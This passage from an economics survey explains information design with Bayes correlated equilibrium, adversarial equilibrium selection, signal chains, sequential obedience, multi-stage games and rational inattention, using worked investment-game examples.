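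Suppose there are two firms, neither firm's investment affects the other's payoff, and x = 0.55. Under the coin rule, both invest in the good state and one, picked at random, invests in the bad state. This is a BCE in which at least one firm always invests. It is not stable, because the firm that invests in the bad state sees that the other has stayed out, concludes that conditions are bad, and withdraws. In a Bayes stable equilibrium, the probability of the good state must be at least 0.645 given any combination of actions in which at least one firm invests. Such combinations can therefore occur at most 0.5/0.645 = 77.5 per cent of the time.

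Koh applies Bayes stable equilibrium and BCE to where McDonald's and Burger King open outlets in the United States. Under the same assumptions about information, the identified set from Bayes stable equilibrium has at most 5 per cent of the volume of the set from BCE. This volume is the product of the lengths of all the parameters' intervals, so it overstates the gain in precision for any one parameter. With ten parameters, for example, 5 per cent of the volume would mean that the typical interval was about a quarter shorter.

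The method also assumes that firms could change their decisions at little cost. Koh argues that the key question is whether outcomes are stable because revising decisions is expensive, and treats the costs of revision as negligible compared with long-run profits. That seems more reasonable for outlets that have operated for many years than for new ones.

### When only the actions are on record

An analyst who knows how often the firm invests in each state can check obedience directly, but usually she knows only how often it invests overall. Doval, Eilat and colleagues (2024), in *Revealed Information*, give the example of a judge who decides on bail. An outsider can count how often the judge grants bail, but has no record of how those decisions correlate with whether defendants would have reoffended.

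The question is then whether any BCE has both the given prior ψ and the observed frequencies of actions, written ν(a). In *The Core of Bayesian Persuasion*, Doval and Eilat had proposed two sets of inequalities as a test. Let Δ*(a) be the set of posteriors at which action a is optimal. For every state θ,

Σ_a ν(a) min μ(θ) ≤ ψ(θ),

and for every pair of actions a′ and a″,

Σ_a ν(a) max Σ_θ μ(θ)[u(a″, θ) − u(a′, θ)] ≥ Σ_θ ψ(θ)[u(a″, θ) − u(a′, θ)],

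where the minimum and the maximum are over the posteriors μ in Δ*(a). The first inequality compares the prior probability of a state with the least probability that the observed actions require. The second makes the same kind of comparison for the advantage of one action over another, since that advantage must also average to its value under the prior.

Suppose someone guesses which of three events has happened, earns 1 if he is right and 0 otherwise, and names each event a third of the time. He names an event only if he thinks its probability is at least 1/3, so the first inequality requires a prior of at least 1/9 on each event. The second inequality compares naming event 1 with naming event 2. His expected gain from naming event 1 instead of event 2 is at most 1 when he names event 1, 0 when he names event 2, and ½ when he names event 3. The average of these limits is ½, so the prior probabilities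 of any two events can differ by at most ½. This rules out a prior of (0.7, 0.15, 0.15), because no information could lead someone with that prior to name each event a third of the time.

Doval and Eilat stated in 2023 that these inequalities are sufficient for any finite number of states, but in the later paper, Doval and colleagues prove this only for up to three. For some special kinds of payoffs, including every problem with two actions, they give separate tests that work with any finite number of states. In general, with more than three states, data that fail the original inequalities are still inconsistent with every information structure, but data that pass may be too.

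A related result determines which reports could have produced the observed actions. For every set B of actions, the person must choose from B at least as often as the report makes only actions in B optimal. If the firm invests 70 per cent of the time, its posterior can be strictly above 0.645 at most 70 per cent of the time and strictly below it at most 30 per cent of the time. The 2023 paper takes its name from this condition, which has the same form as the core in cooperative game theory, where every coalition must receive at least what it could get alone.

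Doval and Eilat also show how to test for private information when players do not affect each other's payoffs. If all information is public, the players can be treated as one person who chooses the whole action profile and receives the sum of their payoffs. Suppose the two firms both invest in half of all markets and exactly one invests in the other half. With public information, both firms have the same posterior, and it must be at least 0.645 whenever either invests. Since at least one always does, the average posterior would be at least 0.645, but it must equal the prior of 0.5. At least one firm must therefore have private information, and the analyst can tell this without seeing any states.

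### Is the predicted set too large?

The price discrimination theorem is striking, but it predicts little because it allows almost any outcome. Koh's study has the same problem when Koh assumes nothing about what the two burger chains know, because the identified set is then too large to be informative. An analyst who does not know the payoffs either can predict nothing, since, as Doval and colleagues point out, one can explain any choices by supposing that the person is indifferent among the options.

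One reply is that a large set shows how much a sharper prediction depends on assumptions about information. For example, if an economist concludes from one division of the market that price discrimination harms consumers, that conclusion depends on the division. The size of the set also depends on the question. *Information, Market Power and Price Volatility* (Heumann, Bergemann and Morris, 2019) studies traders who submit demand schedules. In its model, information can produce any degree of market power, from perfect competition to so much that trade stops, even when the traders know almost everything. But the variance of the price is always below the variance of the aggregate shock, so an analyst can limit price variance without making any assumption about information.

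The analyst can also shrink the set by assuming that the players have some minimum information. In auctions, assuming that bidders know their own values narrows the possible outcomes considerably. Koh gets an informative set by assuming that McDonald's has accurate information about what affects its own profits, while Burger King may know nothing. Under some common stronger assumptions, no parameter values fit the data. The analyst still needs assumptions about information, but can use weak ones and see what each contributes.

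### The common prior

BCE also assumes that all players start from the same prior and agree on how their information arises. Bergemann and Morris (2017), in *Belief-free rationalizability and informational robustness*, work out what remains without this assumption. They compare four concepts, which differ in whether there is a common prior and in whether the players' extra signals can be informative about the state:

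| | signals may be informative about the state | signals can only coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| common prior | Bayes correlated equilibrium | belief-invariant Bayes correlated equilibrium |
| no common prior | belief-free rationalizability | interim correlated rationalizability |

Belief-free rationalizability depends only on what each player considers possible. We start with all actions and repeatedly delete those that are not optimal under any belief the player could hold, until nothing more can be deleted. At each step, such a belief can give positive probability only to states and types of the other players that the player considers possible, and to actions we have not yet deleted.

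Neither of the single firm's actions can be deleted, because investing is optimal if the firm is sure the state is good, and staying out is optimal if it is sure the state is bad. The firm could misread its signals so badly that it always invests, so the 77.5 per cent ceiling no longer holds.

An example of speculative trade shows what the common prior rules out. Suppose two traders can each accept or refuse a bet in which one's gain is the other's loss. Refusing pays 0, and accepting when the other refuses costs a small fee. In any BCE, each trader's expected payoff is at least 0, because he could always refuse. The two payoffs add up to at most 0, so neither trader can expect to gain. Without a common prior, both may accept, each expecting to win. Belief-free rationalizability allows this whenever each thinks it possible that he gains, thinks it possible that the other thinks so too, and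 so on.

Bergemann and Morris describe the concept as very permissive by design, but it can still give sharp predictions. Only one action per player survives the deletions if each player knows his own payoff characteristics and these matter enough compared with everyone else's.

Bergemann and Morris defend the common prior with an argument from Dekel and co-authors (2004). Equilibrium already assumes that players correctly predict each other's behaviour, and the natural explanation is that they have learned it from experience. But they would also learn from that experience how often each state occurs, which would give them a common prior. Someone who accepts equilibrium for this reason has little reason to reject the common prior. The defence suits bidders who meet in hundreds of similar auctions better than investors facing a new technology, who have had no chance to learn the odds or each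 other's behaviour.

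## What if the sender cannot choose which equilibrium is played?

So far, the receivers have always played the equilibrium the sender prefers. But an obedient rule can allow other equilibria. For example, two firms that gain from investing together may both stay out even though the government tells them to invest, and the government then gets nothing.

Let C be a communication rule, E(C) the set of equilibria of the game it creates, and V(C, b) the sender's expected payoff when the receivers play equilibrium b. Bergemann and Morris compare two problems:

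- best case: choose C to maximise the highest V(C, b) over b in E(C)
- worst case: choose C to maximise the lowest V(C, b) over b in E(C).

By the equivalence theorem, the best-case value is the maximum of V(σ) over all BCE. The worst-case value, which assumes that receivers play the equilibrium worst for the sender (adversarial selection), is generally lower.

A regulator designing a stress test has good reason to plan for the worst case. If she could choose the equilibrium, she could publish everything she knows about the bank and select the equilibrium without a run. Nicolas Inostroza and Alessandro Pavan therefore assume that depositors run whenever running is consistent with equilibrium. Russell Cooper gave another reason in 1994, arguing that people stick to what they did in the past until changing is the only action they can justify, which leads to the equilibrium with the least change.

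An analyst looking for the worst outcome may need the opposite assumption, that the players play their best equilibrium. Gabriel Carroll asked in 2016 how little a buyer and a seller could gain from trade under any information. Refusing to trade is always an equilibrium, so if he had assumed the worst equilibrium, the answer would have been zero whatever the information. He instead looked for the information that makes even their best equilibrium as inefficient as possible.

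### A rare good state

Bergemann and Morris measure the gap between the two cases in a variant of the investment game. A firm's payoff from investing now depends on the other firm in the bad state only:

| | the other firm invests | the other firm stays out |
|---|---|---|
| invest in the bad state | x | −1 |
| invest in the good state | x | x |
| stay out in either state | 0 | 0 |

Here x is between 0 and 1, and we set it to 0.5. The good state has a small probability ε, which we set to 0.05. Firm 1 knows the state and firm 2 knows only the prior. The government wants at least one firm to invest.

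If the government can choose the equilibrium, it doesn't need to tell the firms anything. In either state, each firm gets 0.5 from investing as long as the other invests, so it is an equilibrium for both to always invest.

In the worst equilibrium without further information, firm 1 invests only in the good state and firm 2 never invests, so at least one firm invests only 5 per cent of the time. Firm 2 stays out because its expected payoff from investing would be 0.05 × 0.5 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.925. Disclosing the state to firm 2 would not help, because both firms could still stay out whenever the state was bad.

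### The chain of signals

The government can improve on 5 per cent by giving the firms private signals that overlap. It numbers the possible cases 1, 2, 3 and so on. Case 1 is the good state, and all the other cases are in the bad state. The probability of case k is

ε × ((1 − q)/q)^(k − 1),

where q is a number that the government chooses. (The survey prints k as the exponent, which would make the good state less likely than ε.) The probabilities of all the numbered cases add up to εq/(2q − 1). The rest of the time, the government tells both firms that none of the numbered cases has occurred.

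In a numbered case, each firm learns that the case is one of two neighbours, except that firm 1 recognises case 1. With q = 0.68 the chain begins like this:

| case | state | probability | firm 1 learns that the case is | firm 2 learns that the case is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | 5.00% | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 2 | bad | 2.35% | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 |
| 3 | bad | 1.11% | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 |
| 4 | bad | 0.52% | 4 or 5 | 3 or 4 |

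A firm that hears "k or k + 1" puts probability q on k. We can now work out what each firm must do, one signal at a time:

1. If firm 1 learns that the case is 1, it knows that the state is good and invests, whatever firm 2 does.
2. If firm 2 hears "1 or 2", it puts 0.68 on the good state, where it earns 0.5. At worst, firm 1 stays out in case 2 and firm 2 loses 1. Investing therefore yields at least 0.68 × 0.5 − 0.32 = 0.02, and firm 2 invests.
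3. If firm 1 hears "2 or 3", it knows that the state is bad. But it puts 0.68 on case 2, where firm 2 has heard "1 or 2" and invests. Even if firm 2 stays out in case 3, firm 1 expects 0.02, so it invests.
4. If firm 2 hears "3 or 4", it puts 0.68 on case 3, where firm 1 has heard "2 or 3" and invests. The same calculation applies, and it applies at every later signal.

Investing is therefore the only rationalizable action in every numbered case, meaning the only one that survives repeated deletion, so firms invest in these cases in every equilibrium. Both firms invest in 9.4 per cent of cases, and neither invests in the rest.

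The argument works for any q above 1/(1 + x), which is 2/3 here. A lower q makes the chain's probabilities fall more slowly, so the government wants q as close to 2/3 as possible. Total investment then approaches ε/(1 − x), or 10 per cent, but cannot reach it, because at exactly 2/3 the firms are indifferent and could stay out. Bergemann and Morris note that a long enough finite chain also comes arbitrarily close.

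A public signal does less well. Suppose the government announces "invest" whenever the state is good, and in as many bad cases as it can while keeping firm 2 willing to invest even if firm 1 invests only in the good state. Firm 2 must put probability 2/3 on the good state, so the bad cases can have a total probability of εx, or 2.5 per cent. Firm 1 hears the same announcement and knows that firm 2 will invest, so it invests too. Both firms therefore invest with probability ε(1 + x), or 7.5 per cent. The public signal covers the chain only up to case 2, and private signals add the later cases.

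| what the government can do | probability that at least one firm invests |
|---|---|
| choose the equilibrium | 100% |
| send private signals, worst equilibrium | up to 10% |
| send a public signal, worst equilibrium | up to 7.5% |
| give no information, worst equilibrium | 5% |

### Why the government cannot get more than 10 per cent

Bergemann and Morris prove the limit using results by Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris (1997) on what players believe about each other's beliefs. A shorter proof uses the order in which the firms could start to invest.

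For any signals, suppose both firms initially plan to stay out after every signal. They take turns revising their plans, switching to "invest" after a signal only if this is strictly profitable given the other firm's current plan. Investing is at least as attractive when the other firm invests as when it stays out, so neither firm wants to reverse a switch, and the process ends at the equilibrium with the least investment.

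Suppose both firms end up investing in a bad case. The first firm switched while the other was still planning to stay out, so the case counts as a loss of 1 for the first firm. It counts as a gain of 0.5 for the second, which leaves a combined loss of 0.5. If only one firm invests in a bad case, the combined loss is 1.

Firm 1 knows when the state is bad, so its gains in the good state cannot make up for losses in the bad one. Firm 2 does not know this, so its gain of 0.5 in the good state can offset some losses in the bad one. Its expected gain is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, which covers bad cases with a total probability of 0.025/0.5 = 0.05. Adding the good state's probability of 0.05 gives 10 per cent.

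If x were above 1, the second firm's gain would exceed the first firm's loss, so each bad case would help offset the losses in others. Bergemann and Morris note that the government could then make both firms invest with probability 1, however rare the good state is.

### Why bare recommendations fail

Merging the signals, as in the argument behind the equivalence theorem, would replace the whole chain with the single word "invest". Firm 2 would then hear "invest" in the good state and almost as often in the bad state. If it expected firm 1 to invest only in the good state, its expected payoff from investing would be about 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.25, so it would stay out. Firm 1 would then stay out in the bad state, and investment would fall back to 5 per cent.

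By the theorem, following the recommendation is still an equilibrium, but it is no longer the only one. The argument that the firms must invest starts with a signal that makes firm 2 confident enough to invest whatever firm 1 does. Once the signals are merged into one recommendation, firm 2 can't tell whether it received that signal.

The government can choose better recommendations, but two messages per firm limit how long the chain can be. Suppose it says "invest" to firm 2 in cases 1 and 2, and to firm 1 in cases 1, 2 and 3. With q close to 2/3, these cases have probabilities of about 5, 2.5 and 1.25 per cent, so at least one firm invests up to 8.75 per cent of the time. To raise this probability further, the government would need a third message for firm 2. A sender who faces the worst equilibrium may therefore need more messages for a receiver than the receiver has actions, which is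 never true when the best equilibrium is played.

### Whitmeyer's theorem

Whitmeyer (November 2026) shows how general this failure is. His sender assigns a single value 𝒱(S) to the set S of payoffs she could get in equilibrium. This value must lie between the worst and best payoffs in S and change continuously with S. An optimistic sender uses the maximum, a pessimistic one uses the minimum, and others may use something in between, such as the average of the two.

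By the theorem, the sender can restrict herself to obedient recommendations without loss in every game with incomplete information if and only if 𝒱(S) = max S. If she gives any weight to less favourable equilibria, recommendations are strictly worse than richer messages in at least one game, though they may still be good enough in many others.

To prove this, Whitmeyer constructs a game of targets and roles. Two agents each choose between two actions, one of which is the agent's target. The targets are random and independent, and initially neither agent knows his own. A coin toss also gives the agents different roles, which we can call leader and follower. The leader gets 0 if he hits his target and −1 if he misses, whatever the follower does. The follower's payoffs are:

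| | leader hits | leader misses |
|---|---|---|
| follower hits | 0 | −2 |
| follower misses | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the sender gets 10 if both hit, 4 if both miss and 1 if only one hits. (Whitmeyer allows any b > a in place of 10 and 4, and sets the third payoff at (3a − b)/2.) To get 10, she has to tell each agent his target. Each agent has two actions, so he can receive only two different recommendations. She needs both to name the target, so she cannot also reveal the roles.

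An agent who knows his target but not his role averages over the two roles. He expects a payoff of 0 if both agents hit or both miss, and −1 if only one hits, so he only wants to match the other agent. It is an equilibrium for both agents to follow their recommendations, which gives the sender 10. It is also an equilibrium for both to do the opposite, which gives the sender 4, and for each to toss a coin, which gives the sender ¼ × 10 + ¼ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 4.

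Now suppose the sender also announces who the leader is. The leader hits his target because this is best whatever the follower does. The follower can predict this and hits his own target too. This is the only equilibrium, so the sender gets 10 for certain. A sender who averages her best and worst payoffs would value recommendations alone at 7 and recommendations with the announcement at 10.

The sender cannot avoid the problem by adjusting the recommendations slightly. Whitmeyer shows that if recommendations have an equilibrium that gives her nearly 10, they also have one that gives her nearly 4. By adding more actions, arranged in a circle, he builds games whose equilibrium payoffs form any given finite set. For every 𝒱 other than the maximum, recommendations do worse than the longer messages in one of these games.

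### When there is nothing to learn

The result changes if there is only one possible state, so that signals can coordinate players but cannot tell them anything about the state. A pessimistic sender can also restrict herself to recommendations in this case. Players can ignore their signals, so every Nash equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium whatever she sends. Her worst-case payoff therefore cannot exceed her payoff in the Nash equilibrium that is worst for her, and she can guarantee that payoff by recommending actions drawn independently from that equilibrium.

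In Aumann's game of chicken, for example, the mediator's three-way lottery gives the drivers a total of 10 if they follow it. But they could ignore it and play the equilibrium in which one of them always gives way, for a total of 9. A mediator who judges a device by the total in its worst equilibrium therefore cannot get more than 9 from any device.

Whitmeyer characterises all the evaluations for which recommendations are enough in this setting, provided that the sender never values a device less when her payoff from every action profile rises. They have the form

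𝒱(S) = max{min S, h(max S)},

where h is an increasing, continuous function with h(b) ≤ b, which may also take the value minus infinity. Setting h(b) = b gives the maximum, and setting h to minus infinity gives the minimum. Another example is a sender who takes her best payoff minus a fixed penalty, unless her worst payoff is higher. The average of best and worst does not have this form, so for a sender who uses it, recommendations are sometimes inferior even without uncertainty.

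Part of the proof uses a game that Indrajit Ray studied in 2002. Two players each choose x or y. A player who chooses x gets 4/3 if the other chooses x and 7 if the other chooses y. A player who chooses y gets 2 if the other chooses x and 5 if the other chooses y. A mediator recommends x to both players with probability 1/8. Otherwise, the mediator recommends x to only one player, who is equally likely to be either of the two.

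Each player wants to follow these recommendations if the other does. But if both do the opposite, neither wants to change alone, and each earns 4.56 on average instead of 4.10. Ray found a device with more messages that has an equilibrium with the same actions as when both obey, but none with the same actions as when both disobey. This matters to a sender who weighs her best payoff against her worst, if joint disobedience is especially bad for her.

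### Recommendations in a sequence

Finding the best signals for the worst case is still manageable in some games. Morris, Oyama and Takahashi (2024), in *Implementation via Information Design in Binary-Action Supermodular Games*, study games in which each player chooses between a low and a high action, and the high action becomes more attractive as more others choose it. The sender wants players to choose the high action, so her worst equilibrium is the smallest one, in which the fewest players choose it.

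In this case, sequential obedience replaces obedience. If the sender approached the players one at a time and recommended the high action, each player would have to be willing to take it even if he expected only the players approached before him to take it. He does not know his place in the sequence, so he averages over the places he might have.

Let γ be a sequence of players, which may leave some out, and let ν(γ, θ) be the probability of that sequence together with state θ. Write d_i(γ, θ) for player i's gain from the high action when only those before him in γ choose it. Sequential obedience requires, for every player i whom the sender ever approaches,

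Σ ν(γ, θ) d_i(γ, θ) > 0,

where the sum runs over all states and all sequences that include i. The sequence need not describe anything that really happens, since the players still act simultaneously. An outcome is sequentially obedient if some choice of sequences produces it and satisfies the condition.

Morris and colleagues prove that every outcome of a smallest equilibrium is obedient and sequentially obedient. They use the argument in which players switch one at a time, and average each player's gains over the moments at which he switches. Conversely, a sender can produce any outcome that meets both conditions, as long as everyone chooses the high action with positive probability in some state where it is best whatever the others do. Both conditions are linear, so she can still find her best outcome by linear programming.

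The signals that produce the outcome extend the idea of the chain. The sender draws a whole number m, from a distribution so spread out that neighbouring numbers are almost equally likely, and a sequence of players. She tells each player the sum of m and his place in the sequence. With two players, someone who hears 8 may be second, in which case the other heard 7, or first, in which case the other heard 9.

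If everyone who hears 7 or less chooses the high action, sequential obedience makes the high action worthwhile for someone who hears 8, even if someone who hears 9 does not choose it. The argument starts at 1, the number the sender tells both players in a small share of the cases where the state is good. A player who hears 1 is then almost certain that the state is good and chooses the high action whatever the other player does.

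We can apply this condition to the two firms that each gain an extra 0.3 when both invest, with x = 0.55 and equally likely states. In the good state, the first firm in the sequence gains 0.55 and the second gains 0.85, a total of 1.4. In the bad state, they gain −1 and −0.7, a total of −1.7. If the firms are equally likely to be first, the condition holds if the probability that the state is bad and both invest is below 0.5 × 1.4/1.7 = 0.412. The government can therefore make both firms invest up to 91.2 per cent of the time in the worst equilibrium. With a public signal, each firm must be willing to invest alone, so the limit is 77.5 per cent, the same as for a single firm.

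In the rare-state game, sequential obedience also shows how much the government loses because firm 1 knows the state. If firm 1 did not know the state, its gains in the good state would also offset losses, and the limit would rise from 10 to 15 per cent.

*Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (February 2026) applies the condition to groups of agents that decide whether to cooperate. One example has three agents and one state, and its recommendations satisfy ordinary obedience but not sequential obedience.

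### Why everyone moves together

Morris and colleagues work through a game in which two firms can invest, at costs of 7 and 8. A firm that invests earns 9 if the state is good, plus 3 if the other firm also invests. The two states are equally likely, and the sender wants to maximise the expected number of firms that invest.

In the best case, the sender exploits the difference in costs by always telling the lower-cost firm to invest and telling the other to invest in the good state and in four fifths of bad cases. On average, 1.9 firms invest. But under these recommendations, it is also an equilibrium for both firms to stay out.

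In the worst case, the best the sender can do approaches 1.5. Both firms then invest in the good state and in half of the bad cases, and otherwise both stay out. This limit comes from the firms' total gains as they switch to investing one after the other. In the good state, if the cheaper firm goes first, it gains 2 and the other then gains 4. If the other firm goes first, it gains 1 and the cheaper firm then gains 5. The total is 6 in either order, and in the bad state it is always −12. The gains in the good state average 0.5 × 6 = 3, which offsets the losses from bad cases with a total probability of 3/12 = ¼. For both firms to be willing to invest, the cheaper firm has to go first in two thirds of cases.

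A game has a potential if, when players switch actions one at a time, the total of their payoff gains doesn't depend on the order in which they switch. Morris and colleagues prove that when the potential and the sender's payoff are both convex, it is optimal for the sender to have all players choose the same action. Convexity here roughly means that the players are not too different and the sender doesn't prefer them to act differently. Her problem then reduces to persuading a single receiver whose payoff is the potential. She pools the good states with as many bad ones as she can, starting with those that lower the potential least relative to the benefit they bring her, until the average potential is zero.

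### Choosing beliefs instead of messages

For games outside this class, Laurent Mathevet, Jacopo Perego and Ina Taneva (2020), in *On Information Design in Games*, let the sender choose a distribution over the receivers' belief hierarchies. A hierarchy contains a player's beliefs about the state, his beliefs about the others' beliefs, and so on. Given any rule for selecting an equilibrium, including one that picks the worst for the sender, each distribution yields her a payoff. This approach extends concavification, and they use it to find the best signals for a symmetric two-player investment game under adversarial selection.

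Belief hierarchies can be infinitely long, and the chain of signals shows why the sender cannot simply cut them off. In case 20, both firms know that the state is bad, each knows that the other knows, and so on for more than a dozen levels. Yet they must invest. They could stay out if the bad state were common knowledge, that is, if the levels never ended.

Bergemann and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on strategic topology, work out when two information structures are close enough to have similar equilibrium outcomes. The players' beliefs must be similar over many levels, and the players must, with high probability, have approximate common knowledge of that similarity. This is the weakest notion of closeness under which equilibrium outcomes change continuously in every game.

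They then show that the sender can come arbitrarily close to her best value with simple information structures. In a simple structure, each player has finitely many types, and no two types of the same player assign the same probabilities to the states. The chain is not simple, because firm 1 is certain of the bad state both when it hears "2 or 3" and when it hears "4 or 5". But adding a little noise about the state to each signal would make the beliefs differ slightly.

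The result holds for the best equilibrium, the worst, or any other evaluation that changes continuously with the set of equilibrium outcomes. For the best equilibrium, the equivalence theorem had already shown that finitely many messages are enough. For the worst, no general result existed, although economists knew from particular models that simple structures come close.

The theorem requires a rich game, in which every combination of actions is a strict equilibrium in some state. The investment games in this section are not rich, because no state makes one firm strictly prefer to invest and the other strictly prefer to stay out. The theorem also doesn't determine which simple structure the sender should choose.

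The gap between the best and worst cases may also depend on all players acting once and at the same time. *Informational Puts* (2024) studies two-action games in which players can revise their choices over time and gain more from the high action when others choose it. The sender can respond with new information if players fail to act as she wants, which closes the gap completely.

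## What changes when play takes time, information is costly, or the sender also sets the rules?

So far, receivers have acted once and simultaneously, their information has been free, and the sender has taken the rules of the game as given. Dropping any of these assumptions changes what obedience requires, but some version of the equivalence theorem usually still holds.

### Play over several stages

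In *Information Design in Multi-stage Games*, Miltiadis Makris and Ludovic Renou study games with a fixed number of stages. At each stage, chance determines a state, each player observes a private signal, and the players act. States and signals can depend on earlier actions, so this year's investment can change next year's market.

Their decision rule has a part for each stage k:

σ_k(a_k | h_k).

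Here h_k lists all states and signals up to and including stage k, together with all earlier actions and recommendations. The mediator sees the whole list, while each player sees only his own part. The rule is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if no player i gains from any other plan τ_i for responding to what he will see and hear:

E[u_i | everyone obeys] ≥ E[u_i | i follows τ_i and the others obey].

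With one stage, this is ordinary obedience. With several, a player who disobeys early must expect the later recommendations to take this into account.

Makris and Renou prove that these rules produce exactly the outcomes that can arise in a Bayes Nash equilibrium when players receive additional signals at each stage. They add an imaginary player who sees everything, has no stake in the game and reports to a mediator, who sends the additional signals as messages. The revelation principle that Forges and Myerson proved for multi-stage games in 1986 then lets them replace the messages with recommendations. A 2018 version of the paper shows that the set of outcomes stays the same if the players can also communicate through a mediator of their own.

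### Rewarding obedience with later information

Makris and Renou give an example in which player 1 chooses T or B and player 2 then chooses L or R. Player 1's payoff comes first:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| B | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 learns nothing about player 1's choice, player 1 chooses B, player 2 chooses R, and each gets 1. If player 2 sees the choice, player 1 chooses T and each gets 2.

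A sender who wants to help player 1 can do better. She tosses a coin to decide whether to tell player 1 to choose T or B, and tells him privately. She then tells player 2 to choose L if player 1 obeyed and R if he did not. After hearing "L", player 2 thinks T and B are equally likely and expects 1 from either L or R, so is willing to obey. If player 1 hears "T", he gets 2 by obeying and 1 by choosing B, because player 2 would then hear "R". If he hears "B", he gets 3 by obeying. His average payoff is 2.5, and no information can give him more, because player 2 can always secure 1 by choosing R.

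This game has no uncertain state, so the sender's information is only about what player 1 did. Her second recommendation has to depend on his action. If she could only recommend a complete strategy to each player at the start, the only possible outcome would be B and R.

Information about the state can also serve as a reward. Suppose the government wants the firm to run a pilot project this year, before the firm decides whether to invest next year. The pilot costs the firm 0.2 and gives it no information. The government values the pilot at 0.5 and the investment at 1. It promises the firm a report with p_G = 1 and p_B = 0.15 if the firm runs the pilot, and the partial report if it doesn't. The first report is worth 0.2 to the firm and the partial report is worth nothing, so running the pilot is optimal. The government gets 0.5 + 0.575 = 1.075, compared with 0.775 if it ignores the pilot.

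The government has to commit to next year's report now. If it waited until the pilot was over, it would choose the partial report for every firm, and a firm that foresaw this would not run the pilot.

### Why the last stage cannot be solved first

Economists usually solve multi-stage problems backwards, starting with the last stage. Sun and Nayyar (2025), in *Messaging Strategies for Incentivizing Agents in Dynamic Systems*, show that this method can fail badly in dynamic information design. In their example, an agent gets 4 if he avoids the first action and 0 if he takes it. Taking it leads to a second stage, where he can accept or decline a gamble that gives him 10 or −5 with equal probability. The designer gets 100 from the first action and also benefits when the agent gambles.

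In the second stage alone, the designer does best by giving no information. The agent then always gambles, which is worth 20 to the designer and 2.5 to the agent. But 2.5 does not make up for the 4 he would lose by taking the first-stage action, so he doesn't take it and the designer gets nothing. If the designer instead promises to reveal how the gamble will turn out, the second stage is worth 5 to the agent and 10 to her. The agent then takes the first-stage action, and the designer gets 110 in total.

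The problem is difficult because the first-stage obedience conditions multiply the designer's current probabilities by the agent's later payoff, which also depends on the designer's choices. If she fixes the later payoffs, each stage becomes a linear programme. Solving these programmes from the last stage to the first gives an obedient rule, but Sun and Nayyar prove that it is the best one only when agents care about just the current stage.

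Such short-sighted agents make some large problems easy to solve. In one example, ten drivers choose between two routes each day, and everyone observes all past choices and road conditions. The number of possible histories grows exponentially, but only yesterday's road condition affects beliefs about today's. The designer therefore needs to solve only two linear programmes per day.

*Action Recommendations for Sequentially Rational Strategic Agents* (Sun and Nayyar, 2026) applies the backward method to a designer who knows no more than the agents and can only coordinate them. The resulting recommendations are not always optimal when agents look ahead, although the paper states that they are. Suppose that one agent can pay 2 to start a second stage, in which two agents each earn 1 if both choose α, 5 if both choose β, and 0 if they differ. The designer gets 100 if the agent pays, plus 20 if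 both then choose α or 10 if both choose β. Under the backward method she recommends α, so the agent has no reason to pay and she gets 0. Recommending β would give her 110.

The loss may be small in practice. In a simulation of two agents who share a communication channel for ten periods, the method gives the designer 43.3, compared with 44.8 if she controlled both agents directly.

### Threats that nobody would carry out

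A Bayes Nash equilibrium requires players to act optimally only in situations that arise when everyone follows the plan. In a multi-stage game, this allows threats that a player would not want to carry out. Suppose player 2 in the two-player example also has an action P that gives each player a loss of 10 whatever player 1 has done. The sender could then tell player 1 to choose T or B with equal probability, and tell player 2 to choose R if player 1 obeys and P if he does not. Player 1 would obey for an average payoff of only 0.5, although B would always give him at least 1 if player 2 never used P.

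Sequential rationality rules out such threats by requiring each player's action to be optimal, given some belief, even after someone has departed from the plan. Makris and Renou adapt the definition by limiting which recommendations the mediator can make after each history, so that players are always willing to obey. Nobody would want to choose P, so the mediator cannot recommend it. The equivalence theorem holds for two equilibrium concepts that impose this requirement, and the proof works for any equilibrium concept that has a revelation principle.

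### Signals that change the future

The multi-stage theorem also requires that additional signals only inform players and do not affect later states. In a one-stage game, the signals only need to leave the overall probabilities of the states unchanged. Makris and Renou show that this condition is too weak when there are several stages.

In one example, a person acts first and then a state occurs. The state is good with probability 1/2 if he chooses action 0 and 1/6 if he chooses action 1. He gets 1 in the good state and 0 in the bad state, so his best expected payoff is 1/2. Suppose there is also a signal that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it is 0, action 0 always leads to the good state and action 1 never does. If it is 1, action 0 never leads to the good state and action 1 does so a third of the time. Averaged over the signal, each action has the same effect as before. But if he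 sees the signal before acting and matches his action to it, he gets (1 + 1/3)/2 = 2/3, which no Bayes correlated equilibrium allows.

In this example, the signal determines how the state will respond to the player's action, whereas in the original game nothing had yet determined this. An analyst therefore has to specify both how likely each state is and what is already determined when each player acts.

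### Information that players pay for

Learning often takes time or money, and the theory of rational inattention assumes that people choose what to learn by weighing its benefit against its cost. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (Denti and Ravid, 2023) studies which outcomes are possible when an analyst does not know those costs. The paper assumes that learning nothing is free, that strictly more information costs strictly more, and that anyone who can obtain a signal can also obtain any less informative one. Players choose their information secretly before they act.

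An outcome can arise in this way if and only if it satisfies obedience and a condition called separation. Let ρ(·|a_i) be player i's belief about the state and the others' actions when he takes action a_i, and let BR be the set of actions that are optimal for a belief. Separation requires, for every player i and every two actions a_i and b_i that he sometimes takes:

if ρ(·|a_i) ≠ ρ(·|b_i), then BR(ρ(·|a_i)) and BR(ρ(·|b_i)) have no action in common.

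Suppose some action c were optimal for both beliefs. The player could then buy a cheaper signal that did not distinguish between the two cases and choose c in both. He would lose nothing in the game, so he would not have paid for the distinction.

In the investment example, this condition removes the partial report, (0.55, 1). A firm that hears "invest" is indifferent, so staying out is optimal after either recommendation. The firm would do just as well by staying out and learning nothing, so it would not bear any cost to get the report. The same is true everywhere on the sloping edge of the triangle except at (0, 0), where the firm never invests and needs no information. Every other point of the triangle remains, including (0.54, 1), so investment can still be arbitrarily close to 77.5 per cent.

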